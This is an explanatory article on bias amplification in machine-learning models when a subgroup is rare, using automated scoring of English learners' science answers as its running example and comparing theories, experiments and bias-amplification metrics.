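# Bias amplification when a subgroup is rare in the training data, and how to measure it

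## What bias amplification means, and the exam-scoring example used here

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict a larger difference between groups of people than its training data contains. Suppose that in the training data 30% of one group and 10% of another passed a test, and that the model predicts a pass for 33% of the first group and 7% of the second. The gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 26, and the extra 6 points are bias amplification. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) treats it as an effect of the algorithm, since the dataset alone cannot account for it.

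A wider gap does not prove that rarity caused it, though that explanation is common and plausible. One group, or one part of a group, may have supplied too few training examples for the model to learn what good answers from its members look like. Automated exam scoring is convenient for examining this question because human raters have already scored every answer. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score short science answers by California eighth-graders, and compared English learners (students still acquiring English) with everyone else. English learners who earn the top score are very rare in their data.

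### Learning from an average

A scoring model learns from answers that people have already scored. It predicts a score for each answer, and a formula called the loss measures the error. Wang and colleagues use a common loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct score. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

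Most training minimises the average loss over all the examples, an approach called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. With *n* examples, ERM looks for the parameters θ that make this as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × Σ loss(prediction of the model with parameters θ for answer *i*, human score of answer *i*)

"Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the loss is averaged over the available examples to estimate the expected loss over the whole population. Every example has the same weight, 1/*n*, whoever wrote it.

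A large model can nearly memorise its training examples, so a low average loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Practitioners therefore split the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters, the validation set to guide choices along the way, such as when to stop, and the test set only at the end, to measure accuracy and group gaps. In the exam experiments, Wang and colleagues train the model for up to 20 passes through the training set, stop early if three passes in a row bring no real improvement, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the validation set.

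Training also involves chance, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added part of the model are random. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and a training run is one complete training of a model. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model. Overall accuracy usually changes little from seed to seed, but Wang and Russakovsky point out that bias amplification and other fairness measures often fluctuate a great deal. They explain that the usual losses are proxies for accuracy, so two equally accurate models can differ in other respects. A group gap from a single run is therefore weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues trained each of their models with ten seeds.

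### Label gaps, accuracy gaps and widened gaps

A group gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of some outcome. It can exist in the labels before anyone trains a model. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with an imaginary set of pictures in which 30 of 40 women (75%) and 10 of 40 men (25%) are painting, so the group gap in the labels is 50 percentage points.

An accuracy gap, by contrast, means that the model is right more often about one group than about the other. Bias amplification is a third measure, the group gap in the model's predictions minus the group gap in the labels, and it is positive when the model widens the gap. One of the three can easily occur without another, as four made-up classifiers for the same 80 pictures show.

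| Classifier | Women marked as painting | Men marked as painting | Accuracy on women / men | Group gap in predictions | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 100% / 100% | 50 points | 0 |
| Wrongly marks six more women as painting | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 85% / 100% | 65 points | +15 |
| Misses six women who are painting | 24 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 85% / 100% | 35 points | −15 |
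| Wrongly marks six more women, misses six men who are painting | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 85% / 85% | 80 points | +30 |

The second and third classifiers have the same accuracy gap, yet one widens the difference between women and men and the other narrows it. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with a classifier that is always right about men but makes errors about women. The accuracy difference is the same whether those errors over-predict or under-predict painting. Accuracy is even more misleading in the last row, where it is 85% for both groups although the gap in predictions has grown by 30 points.

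A model with perfect accuracy has no bias amplification, because its predictions match the labels. But a model with no bias amplification can still be inaccurate. If 30 of 40 women are painting, a classifier that misses six of them and wrongly marks six of the others as painting still puts 30 women in that category. Its amplification is zero, but its accuracy on women is 70%.

A model with zero amplification still reproduces the original gap between groups. The measure therefore differs from fairness criteria such as demographic parity, which requires equal rates in both groups and which a perfectly accurate model fails whenever the labels differ by group. The measure also treats the labels as correct. If human raters were too harsh on one group, a model that copied them faithfully would score zero.

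### The California Science Test

The California Science Test is a state exam that students take in grade five, in grade eight and once in high school. Some questions ask for a few written words or sentences. On the Grade 8 questions in the experiments, human raters gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. These scores serve as the labels, and they contain some error. According to the California Department of Education's *California Science Test 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026), a prospective rater for that year's test had to match the approved score on at least 80% of a set of sample answers.

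The size of any gap depends a good deal on who counts as an English learner. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, used the same exam and reduced the state's seven categories of English proficiency to two groups. One group is current English learners, including adults. The other is students whose home language is English, students who were already fluent when first assessed, and former English learners later reclassified as proficient. They excluded students whose status was undetermined or unknown.

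So a student who becomes proficient leaves the English-learner group and joins the comparison group, which explains part of the label gap. In 2024–25, 53,973 of the 429,481 eighth-graders with valid scores were English learners. Of these, 1.9% met or exceeded the state standard, compared with 31.2% of reclassified students and 36.8% of students whose home language is English. These results are for the whole test, which is mostly not written answers, but there is also a large gap in the human scores on written answers. In Guo and colleagues' study, the median difference in average human score on the questions with the most data was 0.54 points on the two-point scale. A scoring model that always agreed with the raters would reproduce this gap without amplifying it.

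In Wang and colleagues' data, English learners wrote about 14.2% of the responses, with a range from 11.7% to 17.0% across questions. On the median question, 3.76% of their responses got the top score of 2. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that top-scoring answers by English learners make up about 0.5% of all responses. A few questions have a much higher share of top scores among English learners, which raises the mean to 8.28% and would put the figure nearer 1.2%. The rare subgroup is defined by group and label together, since English learners as a whole are a sizeable minority.

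Many questions have only about 200 responses from English learners, and in about 60% of those questions ten or fewer earned the top score. A test set drawn from such a question would contain at most a handful of top-scoring responses from English learners, so Wang and colleagues instead took five questions with roughly 200,000 responses each and shrank the training data themselves. They split each question's responses into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, then kept only 1% of the training portion. That leaves about 1,400 training responses per question, about 210 of them from English learners. Based on their counts, between about 5 and 26 of those 210 would have the top score. The validation and test sets stay at full size.

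The small training set is artificial but plausible. In 2024–25, AI models scored all 25 of the written-answer questions that counted towards students' results. For grades five and eight, ETS, which runs the exam for the state, builds such models from at least 1,800 human-scored responses per question. ETS extracts linguistic features from each answer and fits a statistical model, such as a linear regression, to them. Wang and colleagues instead adapted BERT, a general-purpose language model from 2018, to choose between the three scores, so their experiments do not show how the state's own scorer treats any students.

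### Why a wider gap matters

Suppose a question asks why a metal spoon in hot soup soon feels hot. One student writes, "Thermal energy is transferred through the metal by conduction." Another writes, "The hot of the soup go in the spoon because metal let the heat pass fast." Both answers are correct on a rubric that credits the science. But if nearly all the top-scoring answers in the training set resemble the first, a model may learn to treat that style as a sign of a good answer and take a point off the second student for phrasing. Wang and colleagues are concerned with students like the second, who know as much as the others but use valid wording that is unusual in the data.

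The scores go to students, parents and teachers, and the state uses them to hold schools accountable. Wang and colleagues also suggest a feedback loop in which low scores discourage students from the minority group, who then give fewer strong answers for the next model to learn from. They offer no data on that step, so it is best read as a conjecture, but the direct harm does not depend on it.

Such harm can also be hard to see in a group average. If a scorer took a point away from every top-scoring English learner on the median question, the average score of English learners would fall by less than 0.04 points.

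In the earlier study, Guo and colleagues trained BERT scorers for 21 questions on four mixtures of data (English learners only, other students only, the natural mix, and equal numbers of each) and compared the gap in average scores between the two groups. The gap did not widen significantly when the training data kept the natural mix. On the six questions with about 30,000 responses from English learners, the median gap was 0.539 points in the human scores and 0.543 in the model's. Where the gap did change significantly, it shrank, and not always for a good reason. On questions with only about 200 responses from English learners, a model trained on those responses alone cut the median gap from 0.49 to 0.14, but its median accuracy was 54%, against 76% for the natural mix. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave everybody the same mark.

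The lack of a significant widening is weaker evidence than it looks. Guo and colleagues tested across questions, and one of their three size groups had only five. With five pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so no widening in that group could have been significant at the usual 0.05 level. They also measured average scores, while Wang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, looked at the top score and did report a widening.

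The two studies can both be right, and comparing them means settling the following questions, in this order:

1. Which gap? The average score and the share of top scores are different outcomes, and a model can preserve one while it widens the other.
2. How large is the widening, in percentage points and relative to the gap that the human raters had already recorded?
3. Could it be chance? Another seed gives another model, and another sample of test students gives another estimate for the same model.
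4. Did rarity cause it? The subgroup is small, but its answers may also be harder to score for reasons that more examples would not fix.
5. What follows? Collecting more answers from high-scoring English learners is slow and expensive, and worth it only if the shortage of such answers is what widened the gap.

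## Why training for low average error can widen a gap when a group is rare

Empirical risk minimisation counts every training answer equally, so a group that supplies few answers has little influence on the average error. Wang and colleagues attribute the widened gap to this small influence. Their arithmetic is correct, but a small influence does not widen a gap by itself. Other conditions must also hold, and researchers disagree about how often real models meet them.

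### Each group's weight in the average

Let *n* be the number of training answers and *n_g* the number from group *g*. The losses in a group add up to *n_g* times the group's average loss, so

average loss = Σ (*n_g*/*n*) × (average loss in group *g*), summed over the groups.

Training reduces the loss in small steps against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the same weights carry over:

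gradient of the average loss = Σ (*n_g*/*n*) × (gradient of group *g*'s average loss).

The groups can be as narrow as you like, as long as each answer belongs to exactly one. At the rates given earlier for the California data, a training set of 1,400 answers divides as follows.

| Part of the training set | Answers | Weight in the average | Expected number in a batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 1,201 | 85.8% | 13.7 |
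| English learners below the top score | 192 | 13.7% | 2.2 |
| English learners with the top score | 7 | 0.5% | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues update their model after every batch of 16 answers, and one pass through the training set takes 88 batches. The seven answers from top-scoring English learners can appear in at most seven of those batches, or roughly one in 12. The other batches contribute no gradient from this group.

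Suppose a change to the parameters would cut the loss on each of the seven answers by 1, a large improvement. Because those answers carry only 0.5% of the weight, the average loss would fall by only 0.005. If the same change raised the loss on each of the other 1,393 answers by slightly more than 0.005, the average would go up, and training would steer away from it.

A low weight is different from a low count, however. The full training portion of one of the large questions holds about 140,000 answers, and at the same rates about 750 of them would be top-scoring answers from English learners. Their weight is still 0.5%, because Wang and colleagues cut both groups by the same factor when they kept 1% of the data. If the weight alone caused the widening, a model trained on all 140,000 answers would widen the gap just as much. The earlier study by Guo and colleagues suggests it would not, since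 the gap in average scores hardly changed on their largest questions, although they did not look at the top score separately.

### When a small weight does harm

If one scoring rule is right for both groups and the model can learn it from the 1,201 answers by other students, the low weight does not hurt English learners. It can hurt them only if no single function available to the model works for both groups, or if such a function exists but the data contain too few answers from English learners for training to find it.

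A regression with one variable illustrates the problem when a single function cannot fit both groups. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, prediction = slope × *x*. The true slope is 1 for the 97 majority points and 2 for the 3 minority points. Least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives a slope of Σ*xy* / Σ*x*². If every point has *x* = 1, the slope is (97 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 100 = 1.03. The prediction is off by 0.03 for the majority and 0.97 for the minority.

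The table repeats the calculation with other values of *x* for the three minority points, while the majority points stay at *x* = 1.

| *x* for the minority points | Fitted slope | True average of *y*, majority / minority | Average prediction, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1 / 2 | 1.03 / 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 1.002 | 1 / 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1 / 20 | 1.76 / 17.6 |

When *x* is 1 for everybody, the model fits the minority badly but removes the gap between the groups. When *x* is 0.25 for the minority, the same kind of error widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.75. A poor fit for the rare group can therefore move the gap either way. The exam resembles the second case if *x* is the amount of typical high-scoring phrasing in an answer, because English learners use less of it even when they know the science. Wang and colleagues expect errors in that direction, but the split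 of the gradient does not imply it.

It is also doubtful that the exam scorer has to fit both groups with one function. The straight line fails because it cannot distinguish a minority point from a majority point, but BERT, the language model behind the scorer, often can distinguish the groups. Wang and colleagues compared answers that had received the same score, and a linear classifier on BERT's internal representation separated English learners' answers from the others with an area under the curve of 0.79 to 0.83. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random answer from one group above a random answer from the other, and chance would be 0.5. A scorer that detects the difference could in principle treat the two styles differently, so a shortage of rare examples is more likely to be the problem.

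The argument also overlooks the size of a group's average gradient. The weight *n_g*/*n* multiplies that gradient, so a rare group can still strongly affect the fit if its gradient is large. In the third row of the table, three points out of a hundred pull the slope up to 1.76, because with *x* = 10 they contribute 300 of the 397 units of Σ*x*². *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024), a theoretical study of a network with one hidden layer, makes the related point that raising the minority's share of the data does not always improve the results, and makes them worse if that group's inputs vary widely.

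With cross-entropy, the size of each answer's gradient also changes during training. The gradient on the correct score's logit has a size of one minus the probability that the model gives to that score. Early on, the model is unsure about every answer, so these gradients are similar in size. Suppose that later it gives the correct score a probability of 0.99 on the 1,393 common answers and 0.1 on the seven rare ones. The gradient sizes then add up to 13.9 for the common answers and 6.3 for the rare ones. The rare answers contribute 31% of the total, although their weight in the average is still 0.5%.

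This suggests that training does little to fit rare examples at first and fits them later, and experiments on rare classes support this. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that the loss on the minority class mostly rose in the early passes, while training accuracy on that class fell to 0%. The networks labelled nearly everything as the majority class before they began to recover, then learned the minority class more slowly. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) gives a theory of this early drop. Both papers study rare labels rather than rare groups, and the exam subgroup is a mixture of the two.

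If the model learns the rare examples last, it matters when training stops. Wang and colleagues use early stopping that ignores improvements smaller than 0.001, and they choose which version to keep by validation accuracy, which counts every answer equally, as the training loss does. If the 0.001 refers to accuracy, it corresponds to about 30 of the roughly 30,000 validation answers, of which about 160 are top-scoring answers from English learners. If the model improved only on those 160, nearly a fifth of them would have to change from wrong to right for the improvement to count. The stopping rule could therefore end training while the model is still improving on the rare subgroup, although nobody has tested whether it did.

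Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use a known result about logistic regression in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. If a model has enough parameters to classify all the training points correctly, continued training approaches the classifier with the widest margin around those points, whether or not the loss gives extra weight to the minority. The solution therefore no longer depends on *n_g*/*n*.

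### The majority-only solution

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea that training learns the majority first in theorems. They split the average loss *L* into the majority's part, *L*₁, and the minority's part, *L*₀. They call a predictor "stereotypical" if the gradient of *L*₁ is zero at its parameters, and "representative" if the gradient of *L* is zero there. In the regression with *x* = 1 everywhere, the stereotypical slope is 1 and the representative slope is 1.03.

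Their main theorem limits the distance between a stereotypical solution and its representative partner. It requires *L*₁ to curve by at least δ in every direction near its solutions, and the gradient and curvature of *L*₀ to stay below a number τ that is small compared with δ. It also restricts how fast the curvature can change. Each stereotypical solution then has exactly one representative partner, at most 4τ/δ away. For the regression, with loss measured as half the squared error and slopes between 0 and 2, δ is 0.97 and τ is 0.06, so the theorem allows a distance of up to about 0.25. The actual distance is 0.03.

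This distance is governed by the ratio of the largest curvature of *L*₀ to the smallest curvature of *L*₁. The ratio can be small because the minority has few examples or because its examples vary little. In linear regression, it equals the ratio of group sizes times the ratio of variability. With *x* = 10 for the minority points, it is 300/97, or about 3.1, so the theorem is uninformative, and the fitted slope is indeed far from 1.

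The short distance between the two solutions hurts the minority, because whatever the model learns about the minority lies in that small difference. Bachoc and colleagues also show that, when the imbalance is strong, a step that lowers the total loss lowers the majority's loss almost everywhere in parameter space. The exceptions are where the majority's gradient is no larger than the minority's, which in the regression means slopes between 1 and 1.03. Gradient descent starting from a slope of 0 in effect trains on the majority until it reaches 1, and only then begins to give up some of the majority's accuracy to improve the minority's.

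The last stretch is slow because the gradients there are tiny. If the slope moves continuously at a speed equal to the gradient, it takes about 3.5 units of time to go from 0 to 1. Covering 99% of the remaining 0.03 takes another 4.6 units. Bachoc and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of extra training time for general losses, expressed as a ratio they call the "catch-up overcost".

Their main experiment used CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of a standard collection of small photographs, with a minority of about 3%. They first trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the majority alone, then continued from that solution on all the data until the parameters had practically stopped approaching their final position. Over 30 runs, this second stage took an average of 469 passes through the data, with a standard deviation of 9.4, although the parameters moved by only 0.6% of their total length.

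The 469 passes come from a run that was deliberately started at the majority-only solution, so they don't show how long the delay would be in an ordinary run, which starts from random parameters and sees the minority from the beginning. They also measure how long the parameters took to move, and accuracy on the minority may recover well before that movement ends. In further experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, EuroSAT satellite images and the Adult table of census records, mostly with three runs each, Bachoc and colleagues measured how long a model took to reach set levels of accuracy. They again linked learning about the minority to the length of training, including with AdamW, a popular optimiser, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. However, they measured accuracy on the training data, where a model can score well on a handful of minority examples by memorising them.

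The theorem is also hard to apply to very large models, because it needs *L*₁ to curve appreciably in every direction. BERT has more than a hundred million parameters, so with 1,400 training answers its loss must be nearly flat in most directions. Bachoc and colleagues point out that a small penalty on large parameters technically removes the flatness. But the resulting δ would also be small, and 4τ/δ could then be too large to be informative. The theorem is probably best treated as exact for simple models and suggestive for the exam scorer.

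The choice of optimiser also matters. A follow-up paper, *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026), compares idealised versions of several training methods. Plain gradient descent slows down as the gradient shrinks. "Sign descent", the paper's stand-in for Adam and AdamW, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so it moves every parameter at the same speed. In the regression, sign descent would reach a slope of 1 after one unit of time and 1.03 after 1.03 units, which is 3% longer, compared with roughly 130% longer for plain gradient descent. The paper's general bounds on the time needed to leave the majority-dominated region also worsen much less for sign descent as the minority shrinks. In experiments on language, tables and images, AdamW and a newer optimiser, Muon, did better on minority data than plain stochastic gradient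 descent.

Wang and colleagues trained their scorer with AdamW, so their delay is probably shorter than the CIFAR-2 experiment would suggest. Leaving the majority-dominated region is still a weak guarantee, because by Lezane and colleagues' definition it means only that training has begun to favor at least one possible minority, which may not be the one that matters.

### Weak cues and too little data

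The arguments so far depend on the size of the minority relative to the majority. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) describes a mechanism that depends mainly on the total amount of training data. When data are scarce, gradient descent gives too much importance to weak features, inputs that each carry only a little information about the answer.

Leino and colleagues simulated two equally common classes, 0 and 1. One strong feature pointed to each class, and many weak features all pointed to class 1. A weak feature differed between the classes by the same average amount as a strong one but had ten times the variance, so the optimal classifier would give it a tenth of the weight. They trained logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. The trained models gave the weak features too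 much weight. Noise in those features pushed examples of class 0 across the decision boundary, and the models predicted class 1 too often.

Both the excess weight and the over-prediction shrank as the training set grew. The effect also required many weak, sufficiently noisy features pointing the same way. It depended partly on the training method, since other ways of fitting similar linear models produced less of this bias or very little.

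The effect also appears outside simulations. Leino and colleagues trained a deep network to predict whether raters had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", and it predicted that label 7.7 percentage points more often than it occurred. When they kept only the most influential features in the final layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. This suggests that the weaker features added to the excess without improving accuracy.

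This study measured how often a model predicts a class and did not involve groups, so applying it to the exam takes an extra step. In short science answers, the weak cues might be a technical word, a well-placed "because" or a correct article. Each is weak evidence that the answer deserves 2 points, and most reflect how students who aren't English learners write. A scorer that overweights these cues would take points from a correct answer such as "The hot of the soup go in the spoon". English learners write such answers more often, so their rate of predicted top scores would fall further than other students'.

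If overweighted cues cause the gap to widen, more training answers of any kind should reduce the widening, even if the proportion from English learners stays the same, whereas if the 0.5% weight is the cause, only a larger proportion would help. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish these explanations, because they trained on the 1% sample and on versions of it with extra top-scoring answers from English learners.

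Leino and colleagues found bias amplification in simulated data with equally common classes, and they prove that even the best possible classifier can amplify bias.

### Does a larger model treat rare groups worse?

A larger model has more capacity to learn a rare group's pattern, but also more capacity to memorise the group's few examples and learn nothing general. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that memorisation could be the stronger effect. They used photographs in which a misleading cue usually goes with the correct label. In the Waterbirds set, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and in the CelebA set, few blond people are men. The rare groups are exceptions such as waterbirds on land and blond men. They recorded the worst-group error, which is the error rate of the group with the highest error rate.

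On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The large networks classified every training example correctly, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best large model. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

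Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to memorise. A model that relies on the misleading cue fits the majority easily and has to memorise only the minority examples, where the cue fails. A model that relies on the true but noisier cue has to memorise some examples from every group, so the amount it memorises grows with the size of the whole training set. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest parameters, which in their linear analysis is the one that memorises less. If the minority is tiny, that is the solution that uses the misleading cue.

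Simulations with 3,000 examples supported the explanation. Larger models did worse on the rare groups when these made up 10% of the data, but better when the groups were the same size or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the misleading cue with noise. Rarity therefore did harm only together with a misleading cue. If typical phrasing is such a cue in the exam data, memorising seven unusual answers would be an easy way to fit the training set, but it would not help the next student who writes like that.

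These results came from a loss that gives extra weight to small groups. With plain empirical risk minimisation, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) then tested the plain loss on several image networks and BERT, using both pre-trained and randomly initialised models. Larger models did no worse on the rare groups in any setting. Larger pre-trained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Going from a pre-trained ResNet-18 to the much deeper ResNet-152 cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Models trained from scratch did about the same at every size.

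Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave theoretical support for the optimistic view in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* They studied a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, on a problem where the true function differs between the two groups. Making the model larger always reduced its error on the minority. The result reversed for an ordinary linear model when the data had little noise, and Maity and colleagues concluded that linear models are a poor guide to deep networks here. This is also a reason for caution about Sagawa and colleagues' linear analysis, though not about their experiments.

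Later researchers have mostly studied when larger models help rather than whether they do. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models can lower accuracy on the worst group, but generally raise it when combined with suitable pre-training and a balanced mix of classes. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived exact formulas for a simplified network and found that the effect of model size depends on the ratio of input features to training examples. Large models amplified bias when there were more features than examples, especially when the two numbers were close.

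Subramonian and colleagues measure bias by comparing test errors rather than predictions. They divide the difference in test error between two groups under one shared model by the difference when each group has its own model, and count a ratio above 1 as amplification. Their formulas seem to conflict with the advice to train for longer. For models with more parameters than examples, longer training raised the ratio until it levelled off, while very short training left it near 1. Bachoc and colleagues found that more training helped the model learn the minority group. Both findings can hold if the extra training mostly fits the minority's training examples, since a model can fit those well and still make large errors on new ones.

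Pham and colleagues' work with BERT is the most relevant of these results to the exam, because the exam's scorer is also a pre-trained BERT trained with the plain loss. Their results suggest that a larger version would do no worse on rare answers and might do better. But they measured errors, and a model can make fewer errors on its worst group without narrowing the gap in how often it predicts the top score. Wang and colleagues tried only one size of model, so nobody knows whether a larger scorer would have widened the gap less.

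## Choosing a measure of bias amplification

Researchers have defined bias amplification in several ways, and the choice of definition can change even the sign of the result. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) applied two definitions to the same model and got −0.078 with one and +0.063 with the other. The values differ because the definitions count different things and compare the model with different baselines, not because either value is a mistake.

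A made-up test set in roughly the exam's proportions shows how much this matters. In it, 200 English learners and 1,200 other students answer a question, and human raters give the top score to 8 of the English learners (4%) and 240 of the other students (20%), a gap of 16 percentage points. Scorer A agrees with the raters except that it gives no English learner the top score, so its gap is 20 points. Scorer B agrees with them about English learners but gives the top score to 480 of the other students (40%), so its gap is 36 points.

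### Shares of an outcome

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that most later work builds on. They studied photographs with labels for the gender of a person and for an activity or object. For an outcome *o* and a group *g*, their bias score is

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g′*),

where *c* counts how often the two occur together and the sum runs over all groups. It is the share of group *g* among all cases of the outcome. Women made up 66% of the cooking pictures in the training set, but 84% of the pictures that the trained model labelled as cooking, so the amplification for that pair is 0.18.

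To get an overall value, Zhao and colleagues keep only the pairs in which the group's training share exceeds 1 divided by the number of groups, which is one half for men and women. They subtract the training share from the predicted share, add up the differences and divide by the number of outcomes. The result was 0.050 for activities in imSitu, a set of pictures of people doing things, and 0.036 for objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The method needs no human labels for the test pictures, but it assumes that the training and test pictures come from the same population.

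Wang and Russakovsky found that the measure can go wrong when one group is much larger than the other. In their example, 30 of the 90 people in group 1 have the outcome, as do 20 of the 30 people in group 2. The outcome is twice as common in group 2 (67% against 33%). But group 1 supplies 30 of the 50 cases, or 60%, which is more than half, so the measure treats the outcome as typical of group 1. If a model then predicts the outcome for everybody in group 2 and nobody in group 1, the gap between the groups' rates grows from 33 to 100 percentage points. But group 1's share of the predicted cases falls from 60% to zero, so the measure gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

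This also happens with real data. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, less than their share of all the pictures. The model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the data did, and the measure was −0.10.

The measure has the wrong sign when a group's share of the cases lies between one half and its share of the population. In the exam, other students write about 86% of the responses, so this error would occur only if English learners earned the top score more often than other students. They earn it less often, so the sign is right, but the size is still misleading. In the made-up test set, other students hold 240 of the 248 top scores, or 96.8%. Scorer A raises that share to 100%, an increase of 3.2 points, the largest possible. Scorer B raises it to 480 of 488, or 98.4%, an increase of only 1.6 points. The measure therefore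 gives Scorer A the higher value, although Scorer A widens the gap between the groups by 4 points and Scorer B widens it by 20.

Wang and Russakovsky also object that the measure leaves out groups with less than an equal share of an outcome. Suppose two groups of 50 people have the outcome at rates of 80% and 20%. A model that lowers the 20% rate to zero and a model that raises the 80% rate to 100% both widen the gap from 60 points to 80, but the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.033.

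Their remaining objection is that the measure mixes errors about the outcome with errors about the person's gender, because Zhao and colleagues' model predicted both. For example, men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions because the model classified too many people as men. It predicted too few keyboards in the pictures of men, finding them in 0.20% when 0.32% contained one. Wang and Russakovsky moved the decision threshold for gender (the cut-off that turns a predicted probability into a yes or no) so that the model predicted "man" as often as men appeared. That change alone cut the overall amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

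### Rates within a group

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement, directional bias amplification, works with the rate of an outcome inside each group:

BiasAmp→ = 1/(|A| |T|) × Σ [ *y* Δ + (1 − *y*)(−Δ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a group *a* and an outcome *t*, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and outcomes.

- Δ is the change in the group's rate: P(the model predicts *t*, given group *a*) − P(*t* is true, given group *a*).
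- *y* is 1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often in the training data than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if P(*a* and *t*) > P(*a*) × P(*t*). Otherwise it is 0.

A rise in the rate therefore counts as amplification for a group that already has more cases than expected, and a fall counts as amplification for a group that has fewer.

In the example that scored −0.6, group 1 and the outcome occur together in 30 of 120 people, or 0.25. This is below the 90/120 × 50/120 = 0.31 expected if the two were unrelated, so *y* is 0. The group's rate falls from 0.33 to 0, which contributes +0.33. For group 2, 20/120 = 0.17 exceeds 30/120 × 50/120 = 0.10, so *y* is 1, and the rise from 0.67 to 1 also contributes +0.33. The average of the two contributions is 0.33, which has the right sign.

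With two groups and one outcome, the formula reduces to half the change in the group gap. It gives 0.02 for Scorer A and 0.10 for Scorer B, which ranks them correctly. In the exam study, Wang and colleagues adapted this measure to the top score but did not average over groups, so their values are twice what the directional measure would give for the same predictions.

Averaging over many outcomes can also hide amplification, because a widening on one can cancel a narrowing on another. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, trained networks on pictures of digits with artificial corner marks. One network's amplification was about zero on the earlier measure by Zhao and colleagues, although the values for two of the marks were +0.61 and −0.60. Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting each pair separately for this reason. *Men Also Do Laundry* instead averages the absolute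 sizes of the changes, so that zero is clearly the ideal. It also includes combinations of attributes as well as single ones, which can matter a good deal. In imSitu, for example, "unloading" and "indoors" each lean towards men, but unloading indoors leans towards women.

Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a narrower gap counts as much as a wider one. This is a particular problem for a rare group. Suppose the raters gave the 200 English learners eight top scores, and a scorer gives them six in one run and ten in the next. On average the scorer is not biased against them, but with absolute values both runs count as amplification.

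The directional measure can also miss bias when the labels are balanced, because it takes its direction from the labels. Tokas and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of people with earlier arrests, using a sample in which exactly half of each racial group was arrested again within two years. A decision tree predicted a new arrest for 800 of 1,748 African-American people (46%) and 603 of 1,748 white people (34%). The directional measure was zero because, with no imbalance in the labels, *y* is 0 for every pair and the changes for "arrested again" and "not arrested again" cancel. Subtracting the group gap in the labels from the gap in the predictions gives 11 points. The exam study also subtracts gaps, with the direction fixed in advance as other students minus English learners, so it avoids this problem.

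### From group to outcome, or from outcome to group

The version above, which Wang and Russakovsky write as A → T (attribute to task), measures how a person's group relates to errors in the predicted outcome. They also define T → A, which measures how the outcome relates to errors in the predicted group. For T → A, Δ becomes P(the model predicts group *a*, given that *t* is true) − P(group *a*, given that *t* is true). The arrow starts at the variable the calculation holds fixed and does not imply causation.

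To check that the two directions behave differently, they trained VGG16, an image network, to predict both gender and 66 kinds of object in COCO pictures. They did five runs each with the original pictures, pictures with a noisy mask over the people, and pictures with the people fully masked.

| Measure | Original pictures | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' measure | 0.0101 | 0.0141 | 0.0193 |
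| Gender to object (A → T) | 0.0009 | −0.0042 | −0.0051 |
| Object to gender (T → A) | 0.0267 | 0.0425 | 0.0491 |

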